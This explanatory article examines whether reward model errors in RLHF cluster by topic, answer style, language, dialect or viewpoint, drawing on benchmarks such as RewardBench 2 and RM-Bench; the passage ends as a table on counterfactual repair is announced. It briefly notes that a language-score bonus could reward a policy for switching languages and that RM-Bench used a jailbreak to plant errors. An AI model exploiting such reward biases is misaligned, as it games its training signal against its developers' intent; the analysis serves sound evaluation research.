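# Whether reward model errors are concentrated in identifiable regions or scattered

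## What a reward model error is, and how to tell whether errors cluster

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judges. People compare a limited number of answers, and the developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, then use its scores to train the policy, which is the language model that users talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

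Two reward models with the same error rate can distribute their errors differently. The errors may cluster in groups that a person can name, such as long answers, flattering answers or questions about code, or they may be scattered, each with its own cause. Developers who can name a group can collect more comparisons from it, correct its scores and monitor it during training, but they can do little about scattered errors except improve the model everywhere. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that the structure of a reward's errors, more than their rate, determines whether training moves the policy in the right direction.

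### From comparisons to a score

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y^+$, which a judge preferred, and $y^-$, which the judge rejected. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the model gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

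$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the gap between the two responses' scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

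*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another way to read the same formula. Each answer has a fixed worth, which the judge perceives with random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the judge picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. Even a careful judge will sometimes pick the worse of two answers, and will do so 27% of the time if the true gap in worth is 1. The formula therefore implies some disagreement between labels and scores.

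In practice developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A pair has a loss of 0.13 if the score gap is 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 if it is 2 in the wrong direction. The loss doesn't distinguish good reasons for a high score from bad ones, so using any cue that accompanies the preferred answer often enough will lower the loss. Length is one such cue. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets.

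The finished score has two main uses. The simpler is best-of-N: draw N answers from a policy, score them all, keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model as it stood before this stage, and so maximise

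$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two answers to the same prompt the rescaling cancels, which leaves their odds:

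$$\frac{\pi_\star(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y^+\mid x)} = e^{(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of the scores, including mistaken ones. If the worse answer scores 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by $e^{2}$, about 7.4.

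### Topic clusters, attribute biases and scattered errors

A reward model error is a preference pair in which the worse answer gets the higher score, $r(x,y^-) > r(x,y^+)$. The error rate is the share of such pairs in a test set, and random scores would give 50%. The error rate ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, although that size matters for training, as the odds above show. It also depends on the test set. Developers test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called its audit distribution, but a policy under training will produce answers that look different from those.

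Reward model errors can form at least two kinds of cluster. One is the topic cluster, a group of prompts on one subject or task in which errors are unusually common. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a clear example from 65 combinations of reward model and task, spanning five tasks. In six combinations, incorrect answers outweighed correct ones in the top eighth of scores. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

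An attribute bias is undue reward for a feature of the answer, such as length or agreement with the user, and it can operate whatever the prompt is about. Here the property that picks out the errors lies in the difference between the two answers. Wang and colleagues measured both kinds at once. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google language model, and tested it on RM-Bench, whose makers had a language model rewrite each answer so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Each correct answer then meets each incorrect one in all nine combinations of style. Turned from accuracies into error rates, the results for the unmodified reward model are these:

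| Domain | Worse answer plainer | Styles match | Worse answer longer or more formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9.5% | 26.8% | 70.1% |
| Code | 27.0% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Harmful requests, to refuse | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Harmless requests, to answer | 3.7% | 7.8% | 25.1% |

In every row, the error rate rises with the style of the worse answer, by 44 points or more in chat, code and maths. In the middle column, where style favours neither answer, the model is still close to chance on code but nearly perfect on refusals. So this reward model has a strong attribute bias, which is far weaker on refusals than on maths, and its error rate also differs between topics when style plays no part.

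Attribute biases are easy to miss if you look only at topics. Suppose a length bias causes most of the errors and affects every topic equally. Every topic then has the same error rate, so the errors look scattered, even though one short phrase describes most of them. An attribute bias can be easy to describe without being confined to a small region.

Scattered errors share no describable feature with other errors. An auditor can't observe that no such feature exists. They can only report that the features they tested didn't account for the errors, but a feature they didn't test might still explain them.

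### Measuring concentration

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a stated property. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss exceeds the population average by a chosen margin and whose members are coherent enough for a person to interpret. The loss condition is easy to check, but coherence is partly a matter of judgement. Without the coherence condition, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because "all the pairs the model got wrong" would qualify with a 100% error rate.

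A made-up audit illustrates the usual measures. Of 10,000 preference pairs, the reward model gets 2,000 wrong. In 3,000 of the pairs, the worse answer is the longer one, and the model gets 1,350 of those wrong. The right-hand column keeps everything the same except that only 660 of the 2,000 errors fall in those 3,000 pairs.

| Measure | Slice holds 1,350 errors | Slice holds 660 errors |
|---|---|---|
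| Error rate in the slice | 45% | 22% |
| Error rate in the other 7,000 pairs | 9.3% | 19.1% |
| Lift (slice rate ÷ average rate of 20%) | 2.25 | 1.10 |
| Share of all errors in the slice | 67.5% | 33% |
| Variance in errors that the slice explains | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Errors removed by bringing the slice to the rate of the rest | about 1,071 | about 86 |

Developers care about the bottom row, but no single row above it predicts it reliably. The slice with a 33% share of the errors also holds 30% of the pairs, so it would hold nearly that many errors by size alone. Lift corrects for size, but it can be high for a slice that contains few of the errors. A slice of 20 pairs, all of them wrong, has a lift of 5, the highest possible here, but contains only 1% of the errors.

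Variance explained is the natural measure for a whole set of features at once. Each pair is marked 1 if the reward model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the measure is the fraction of the variance in those marks that predictions from the features capture. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, with the reward model's probability of being right in place of the 0 or 1. Variance explained tends to look low. In the left-hand column, the slice holds two thirds of all errors but explains only a sixth of the variance, because the reward model is right on more than half of the pairs in the slice, and the feature shows only where errors are likely, not which pairs are wrong. A study that reports the share of errors in a slice will therefore usually sound far more impressive than one that reports variance explained, even on identical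 data.

The 1,071 is also roughly an upper estimate, because it assumes that the repair does not affect the other 7,000 pairs. That is doubtful for a length bias, since the longer answer is the better one in many of those pairs and the bias was producing correct scores for a bad reason. When Wang and colleagues weakened their reward model's style bias, its accuracy rose on pairs where style had hurt and fell by about as much on pairs where style had helped.

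A slice can have a high error rate even if the property that defines it doesn't cause the errors. *GH-ESD* (2025), which studies image models, adds a dose-response check. If the property describes a way of failing, cases that show it more strongly should fail more often. By the same reasoning, errors from a length bias in a reward model should become steadily more common as the worse answer gets longer relative to the better one. If the error rate jumps for slightly longer answers and then stays flat, the cause is probably something else that correlates with length.

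### Wrong labels

All of these measures take it for granted that the label is right about which answer is worse. Suppose a reward model is truly wrong on 10% of pairs, and the labels are wrong on a random 10%. A pair looks like an error when exactly one of the two is mistaken:

$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.18.$$

So 18% of pairs appear wrong, and half of those are label mistakes. In another 1%, the reward model and the label are both wrong, so the error is hidden. Label mistakes make up a larger share of apparent errors as reward models improve. At a true error rate of 2% and the same label error rate, 11.6% of pairs appear wrong and 84% of those are label mistakes. Random label mistakes have no common feature, so they look like scattered errors and make any real cluster appear weaker. Adding 10% label noise to the audit above would lower the slice's lift from 2.25 to 1.77 and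 its share of apparent errors from 67.5% to 53%.

Label noise in real preference data is hard to measure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise rate in four public preference datasets at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. A rate of 48% would make the SHP labels almost worthless, which suggests that the method counts a lot of honest disagreement as noise. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged the 450 most suspicious of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set and had language models from three providers judge them. At least two of the three confirmed a label error in 118 pairs, and all three did in only 38. All three gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs they judged. For many of the other pairs, there may be no fact about which answer is better.

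The calculation above assumed random mistakes, but real ones are often systematic. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks to flag items where stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no defensible single answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The most common source of these errors was the rule used to build the benchmark, and many of the cases came from RM-Bench. It pairs a correct answer cut down to a few words with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw, and sometimes the detailed answer is still better. These are the pairs that count towards a length bias. Some part of the right-hand column in the table of domains therefore reflects errors in the benchmark, though a gap of 44 points or more is too wide for bad labels alone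 to explain.

Other evidence, however, suggests that most of the hardest test items are labeled correctly. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three annotators rechecked 50 items from RewardBench, another standard test set, chosen from those that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. The annotators' majority verdict matched the original label 98% of the time, though this is a small sample from one benchmark.

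Removing items with doubtful labels can hide a cluster of errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used two language models to judge which answers in its factuality section were accurate, and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but if reward models also fail most often on contested facts, this filtering removed part of the region an auditor would want to find.

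Random label errors in the training data, unlike those in a test, can give a reward model an attribute bias. Reward models' accuracy tolerates a surprising amount of this noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the training labels arbitrary lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 0.843 to 0.757. However, random noise can also strengthen the link between an answer's length and its score. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with a growing share of labels swapped at random. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of the labels swapped, which left the labels with no information.

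### Clusters that arise by chance

Splitting the same 10,000 pairs, with their 2,000 errors, at random into 200 groups of 50 gives an average of 10 errors per group. By chance alone, about six groups will have 16 or more errors, which is an error rate of at least 32% and a lift of at least 1.6. Someone who reads only those six groups looking for a common theme will probably find one.

Software that searches for slices makes this easier to do by accident. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the tool Slice Finder, warned that many slices in a small sample look problematic by chance, and it compared three statistical corrections for the number of slices tested. Newer tools group the failures first, and a person then works out what the failures in each group have in common. That description is a hypothesis, so *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats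 validating it as a separate step.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a procedure called JANUS around this problem. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties before looking at the errors and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS computes the error rate with and without each property. (The paper calls this difference in percentage points the "lift"; the lift used here is a ratio.) It then shuffles the yes/no labels across examples to make decoys, fake properties that have the right group sizes and no connection to the errors. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, if $R$ real ones and $D$ decoys exceed some threshold, the estimated fraction of false finds is

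$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1,R)}.$$

If 5 of 41 properties and 2 of 100 decoys pass, the estimated share of passing properties that passed by chance is 0.16, and JANUS would raise the threshold until that share is at most 0.10. Each property that still passes must then show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction on the holdout set.

The holdout check removes many false patterns, but not all of them. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in one of their audits 50,000 times, so that any pattern found had to be false. JANUS selected at least one false pattern on the discovery set in 23% of the runs and still reported one after the holdout check in 8.5%. With the same holdout check, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, had lower rates of 4.6% and 1.4%. Confirmed patterns also may not be separate problems. In an audit of 160 lookup questions,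 five of the six patterns JANUS confirmed involved the same difficulty, long chains of lookups.

Strict checks also miss real clusters. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 examples, a property that raised the error rate by 15 points passed the checks less than one time in ten, and detection reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, but at that sample size this is weak evidence that errors are scattered. The 10,000-pair audit can detect much smaller differences. Its standard error for the difference between the slice and the rest is about 0.9 points, so an auditor who had named the slice in advance could be confident that even the weak version, 22% against 19.1%, was not due to chance. Repairing that slice would still remove only 86 of 2,000 errors.

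## Error rates by topic, task and language

Most of the evidence on whether errors cluster by topic comes from benchmarks, whose builders sort the test items into categories before anyone scores a reward model. This keeps researchers from searching many groups until one looks bad, but errors concentrated in categories the builders didn't think of stay hidden in the averages.

### Subsets and tasks

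*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% are real user queries that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of the subsets, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the right answer the highest score. A model that scored answers at random would pass 25% of the time.

| Subset | Items | The right answer | The three wrong answers |
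|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain factual errors, some planted on instruction |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Reach an incorrect one |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model shouldn't fulfil | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's question | Answer a slightly altered question |

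The sixth subset, ties, has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The subset's score combines two measures and isn't an error rate, so the next table omits it. The table gives failure rates for four of the strongest reward models in the paper and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge.

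| Model | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 22.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 23.0% | 20.1% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 58.1% | 30.1% | 25.9% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58.1% | 30.1% | 18.7% | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 38.1% | 10.2% | 24.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% |

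Precise instructions were the worst subset for all 21 models in the paper's list of top performers. The best of them, in the first row, failed 21 times as often there as on focus. (A failure is not quite the same as a reward model error, because one bad comparison out of three is enough to fail. A failure rate of 33.7% could mean that anywhere from 11% to 34% of the pairs are wrong.)

For that top model, the precise instructions subset contains 9% of the items in the table and about 28% of the failures, a lift of 3.1. Together, the precise instructions, maths and factuality subsets contain 46% of the items and 88% of the failures. This is strong concentration by the standards of the invented audit, but an item's subset explains only about 11% of the variance in failures.

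A subset with a high failure rate may still contain several unrelated problems. In the precise instructions subset, one prompt might forbid a letter while another asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence. A reward model could fail on these for different reasons, so a developer who collected more "instruction following" pairs might fix one failure but not the other. The published results aren't broken down within the subset, so they don't show whether the 33.7% comes from one cluster of failures or many.

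Some of the weak subsets depend on the training data. *RewardBench 2* reports results for reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two collections of preference pairs. With the Tulu collection, the best model failed on 24.6% of factuality items and 23.8% of focus items. With the Skywork collection, the figures were 37.5% and 7.7%. Across these two subsets, errors were therefore spread almost evenly in the first model and concentrated in factuality in the second. Failure rates on maths depended more on the underlying language model. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached a lower failure rate than those built on Llama models ten times the size. The precise instructions subset had the highest failure rate whatever the data or the base model, so that weakness seems less likely to come from one dataset.

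Further training can also create a new cluster of errors. *VERA* (2026) adapted language-model judges on public preference data with no dedicated safety objective. Their accuracy on the safety subset fell from 81% to 50% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81% to 57% for the 14-billion-parameter one, while their accuracy on the other five subsets rose.

The subsets above differ in task as well as subject. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the task the same across four domains: chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each of 1,097 prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed clearly in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a new prompt for each answer that made that answer the best fit of the four. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is a request for an explanation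 for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model has to identify which style the prompt calls for.

Of the 24 reward models Zhou and Li tested, the best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly. Its error rate was 26.9% on chat, 26.8% on safety, 32.3% on writing and 34.2% on reasoning. The rate on reasoning was about 7 points higher than on chat or safety, but only 1.14 times the model's overall error rate. The task was the same for every subject, and the errors were almost evenly spread across subjects. This suggests that much of the variation in error rates on *RewardBench 2* comes from what the model must detect in an answer, and less from what the answer is about.

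The domain names can also be misleading. Zhou and Li verified that all four answers in RMGAP's reasoning domain are correct, by checking the maths symbolically and running the code. An error there means the reward model missed a request for a style, on a prompt that happens to involve maths. RMGAP's safety domain contains only harmless prompts that sound alarming, with refusals filtered out, whereas the safety subset of *RewardBench 2* rewards refusing. The hardest domain also varied by model. The reward models with a score output did worst on reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worst on writing under all four methods that Zhou and Li used to extract scores from it.

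### Separating style from topic

RM-Bench, the benchmark behind the table of domains in the previous section, lets an auditor measure errors by topic and by style on the same answers. To build it, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of answers in which the wrong one contains a subtle error. For chat prompts, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training, to insert a factual error into a correct answer. For maths and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, they paired refusals with answers that complied.

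The three styles of each answer have a natural order, from short (0) through detailed (1) to detailed with Markdown formatting (2), and the nine pairings fall into three splits:

| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

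A preference for long, formatted text leads to the right choice on Easy pairs and the wrong one on Hard pairs. In one of the paper's examples, a question about Schrödinger's cat, a correct short answer scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

A simple model shows how to read the splits. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $b$ for each step up in style. The score gap in a pair is then

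$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = m + b\,(s^+ - s^-),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two style ranks and $m$ is the margin the right answer earns by its content. Easy and Hard contain the same prompts and nearly the same content, so $m$ is about equal in both and the difference between them measures the style term. A domain's average covers all nine pairings, and across these the style terms sum to zero. Differences between domain averages therefore mostly reflect $m$, how well the model judges content on that subject. If topic alone organised the errors, Easy and Hard would have the same error rate within each domain. If style alone did, the domains would match and the splits would diverge.

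For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the original paper, the error rate was 11.0% on Easy, 25.3% on Normal and 53.4% on Hard, a gap of 42 points. The range between domains was about as wide, with error rates of 4.3% on safety, 30.5% on chat, 39.4% on maths and 45.5% on code. Without safety, the domains differ by only 15 points, while the gap between Easy and Hard is about 60 points within both chat and maths. The unmodified reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 still got 57.6% of Hard pairs wrong.

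Under the formula, a small gap can also hide a large bias. With a bonus of 1 per step, the model gets every Hard pair wrong if the content margin is 0.5 and every one right if the margin is 4. Reward models easily tell refusals from compliance, so a style bonus could be just as large on safety prompts as elsewhere and rarely change the ranking. An attribute bias can therefore look like a topic cluster, because it causes errors only where the model's content margins are small.

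Other cases are harder to explain by the margin alone:

| Reward model | Chat, Easy | Chat, Hard | Maths, Easy | Maths, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 66.1% | 12.4% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 13.8% | 47.9% | 23.8% | 57.0% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 7.7% | 76.3% | 35.1% | 32.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 27.1% | 19.7% | 55.5% | 40.0% |

The third model has one of the larger style gaps in chat but almost none in maths, even though it gets nearly a third of maths pairs wrong and so has many narrow margins that a style bonus could reverse. Its style bias seems to depend on the topic. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Of the 36 models in Liu and colleagues' full results, 32 made more errors on Hard than on Easy and four made fewer. A good first guess is that an unfamiliar reward model prefers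 long answers, but this has to be tested for each model.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was tested on both benchmarks, and its error rate depended heavily on how the wrong answers were made. On RewardBench 2, it failed on 3.8% of general user queries in the focus subset, where the wrong answers address a different question, and on 30.1% of the factuality subset. On RM-Bench's chat pairs with matching styles, where the wrong answers contain a planted factual error, it failed on 20.0%, even though each right answer was compared with one wrong answer instead of three. An error rate for chat therefore applies only to the kind of wrong answer tested. A policy in training produces its own mix of wrong answers, which changes as it learns, so a benchmark's ranking of topics may not hold for them.

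### Language and dialect

Reward model errors also appear to cluster by language. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found a significant gap between English and the others. Models did better in languages with more available data. They also did better where the translation was better, so part of the gap may come from the test material. *mR3* (2025) reports that evaluators trained only on English had the best results on the English RewardBench but fell behind on multilingual tests, and that training in many languages narrowed the difference. According to *CroCo* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats the earlier baselines on the multilingual benchmark.

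Accuracy on pairs doesn't show whether a reward model favors some languages over others, because both answers in a test pair are in the same language, so any bonus for that language cancels out and causes no errors. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same content in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Both kinds of evaluator gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top, and English scored lowest.

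The bonus matters when scores are compared across languages. Zhou and colleagues set a single cut-off at the median score and counted the answers above it. For one Skywork model on safety prompts, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian answers passed, although the model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. In one item, the model put the better answer first in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter would have blocked it in English and let it through in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the bonus might reward a policy for switching languages. An audit of errors on same-language pairs would miss this large, systematic fault.

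The pattern is less clear for dialects of English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench items, both prompts and answers, into African American Language, the variety of English that linguists associate with Black speakers in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models lost accuracy, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the loss was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

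A loss of 4 points is small compared with the gaps between tasks, and some of it may come from the translation rules, whose output speakers rated 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the texts themselves, all 17 models favoured the mainstream version of the machine-translated answers, many of them strongly. On pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 gave the African American Language text the higher score on average, though these texts had no prompt, which is unusual for a reward model's input. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found that the direction varied. Reward models scored isolated dialect words higher than their mainstream counterparts, but scored the dialect lower in full reasoning problems, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. Errors on dialect are therefore hard to correct even though the category is easy to identify, because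 a fixed bonus for dialect text would help in some contexts and harm in others.

### Viewpoint

Opinion questions often have no right answer, but a reward model's scores can be compared with the answers of real groups of people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) put survey questions to seven reward models, scored every answer option, and converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses. On 493 questions from US opinion polls, covering 60 groups, how closely the percentages matched people's answers overall depended mainly on the reward model. The order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. It was most stable for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) and close to random for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South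 with less formal education.

Part of that agreement could be an artefact of the method. If a reward model's scores for the options are close together, the formula spreads its "opinion" almost evenly across them, and the groups whose members disagree most among themselves will look like the best match, whatever the model has learned about their views. But if the order is real, the seven models share a lean that accuracy figures would not measure. Elle also tested for stereotypes, using questions with a labelled correct answer, such as which of two men planted a bomb when the text doesn't say. The models made errors on these questions, but the stereotypes they favoured differed between models.

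## Controlled edits to a single answer

A high error rate for a topic or style shows where a reward model goes wrong, but not why. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, any of which could have caused the error. In the counterfactual method, a researcher rewrites an answer to change one attribute while keeping the substance the same, then compares the two scores. If the scores differ, the reward model responds to that attribute. The three styles in RM-Bench are edits of this kind, although they change length and detail together.

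### Why one rewrite is not enough

The simplest way to measure a length bias is to subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. But the long answers in a dataset may also be more accurate or better written, and the subtraction counts those advantages as an effect of length. An auditor wants the effect of the attribute with everything else fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big],$$

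where $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the same answer with and without the attribute.

A language model can write the missing version, but it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with film reviews. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change only whether it began with a vowel. That change shouldn't affect the score. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, and the rewritten version, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the two would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

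Their solution was to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review so that it began with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. For an answer $y$ that lacks the attribute, the estimate is

$$r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite that adds the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that removes it. The unwanted changes cancel on average if they are the same in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since a model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts and one asked to shorten it may drop them.

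Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models when they corrected for rewriting with double rewrites than when they used simple averages. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. This need not conflict with the large gaps on RM-Bench, where the longer answers also contain more detail and formatting.

### Five attributes, compared with human choices

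A score that changes with an attribute may still be right, because people may like the attribute too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human choices on the same edited pairs. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones), using 100 queries for each. The length, structure and jargon queries came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy queries contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness queries were about language-processing research.

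GPT-4o wrote an answer to each query, rewrote it to add the attribute, and rewrote it again to take the attribute out. The last two versions form the pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Two measures follow:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the attribute.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different answers.

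The table gives averages for four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs.

| Attribute | Reward models choose the answer with it (skew) | People choose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
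| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

(The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration across the five attributes, 39.4%.)

Skew alone would be misleading here, because it is highest for structure, where people and the reward models make nearly the same choices. For jargon, skew is below 50%, but the reward models choose the technical answer more than twice as often as people do. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models agreed with people less often than chance.

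Miscalibration is the share of pairs where the reward model chooses the answer with the attribute and people don't, plus the share where people choose it and the reward model doesn't. The first share minus the second equals the reward model's skew minus the human skew. For sycophancy this difference is close to zero, so the two kinds of error are about equally common. A fixed penalty for flattery would therefore fix some errors and cause others. All of these errors occur on pairs that differ in flattery, but undue reward for flattery explains few of them. Language models used as judges, by contrast, were consistently biased toward flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

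The human choices are an unreliable standard for some attributes. Based on the agreement rates Bharadwaj and colleagues report, the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% for vagueness. The vagueness judges were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. Some edits also changed more than the intended attribute. In the paper's example of a length edit, the longer answer also contains new specifics and more technical words. The prompt printed for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, probably because of a mistake in the appendix. If GPT-4o did receive that prompt, the structure pairs don't isolate structure.

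Part of the bias may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the attributes correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. A small imbalance in the data may therefore become a larger bias in the model. This explanation fits jargon better than length or vagueness. Length and vagueness were related to the training labels in about the same way as to people's choices on the edited pairs, so those biases don't seem to come directly from the labels.

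### Repair with counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edits to repair the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the preferred answer unchanged, so the new pair taught the model to give the answer with the attribute a lower score. They trained on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, and for the structure and jargon attributes they added some ordinary examples.

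Combining the reported changes in skew and miscalibration shows which kind of error the training removed and which it added. All figures are percentage points:

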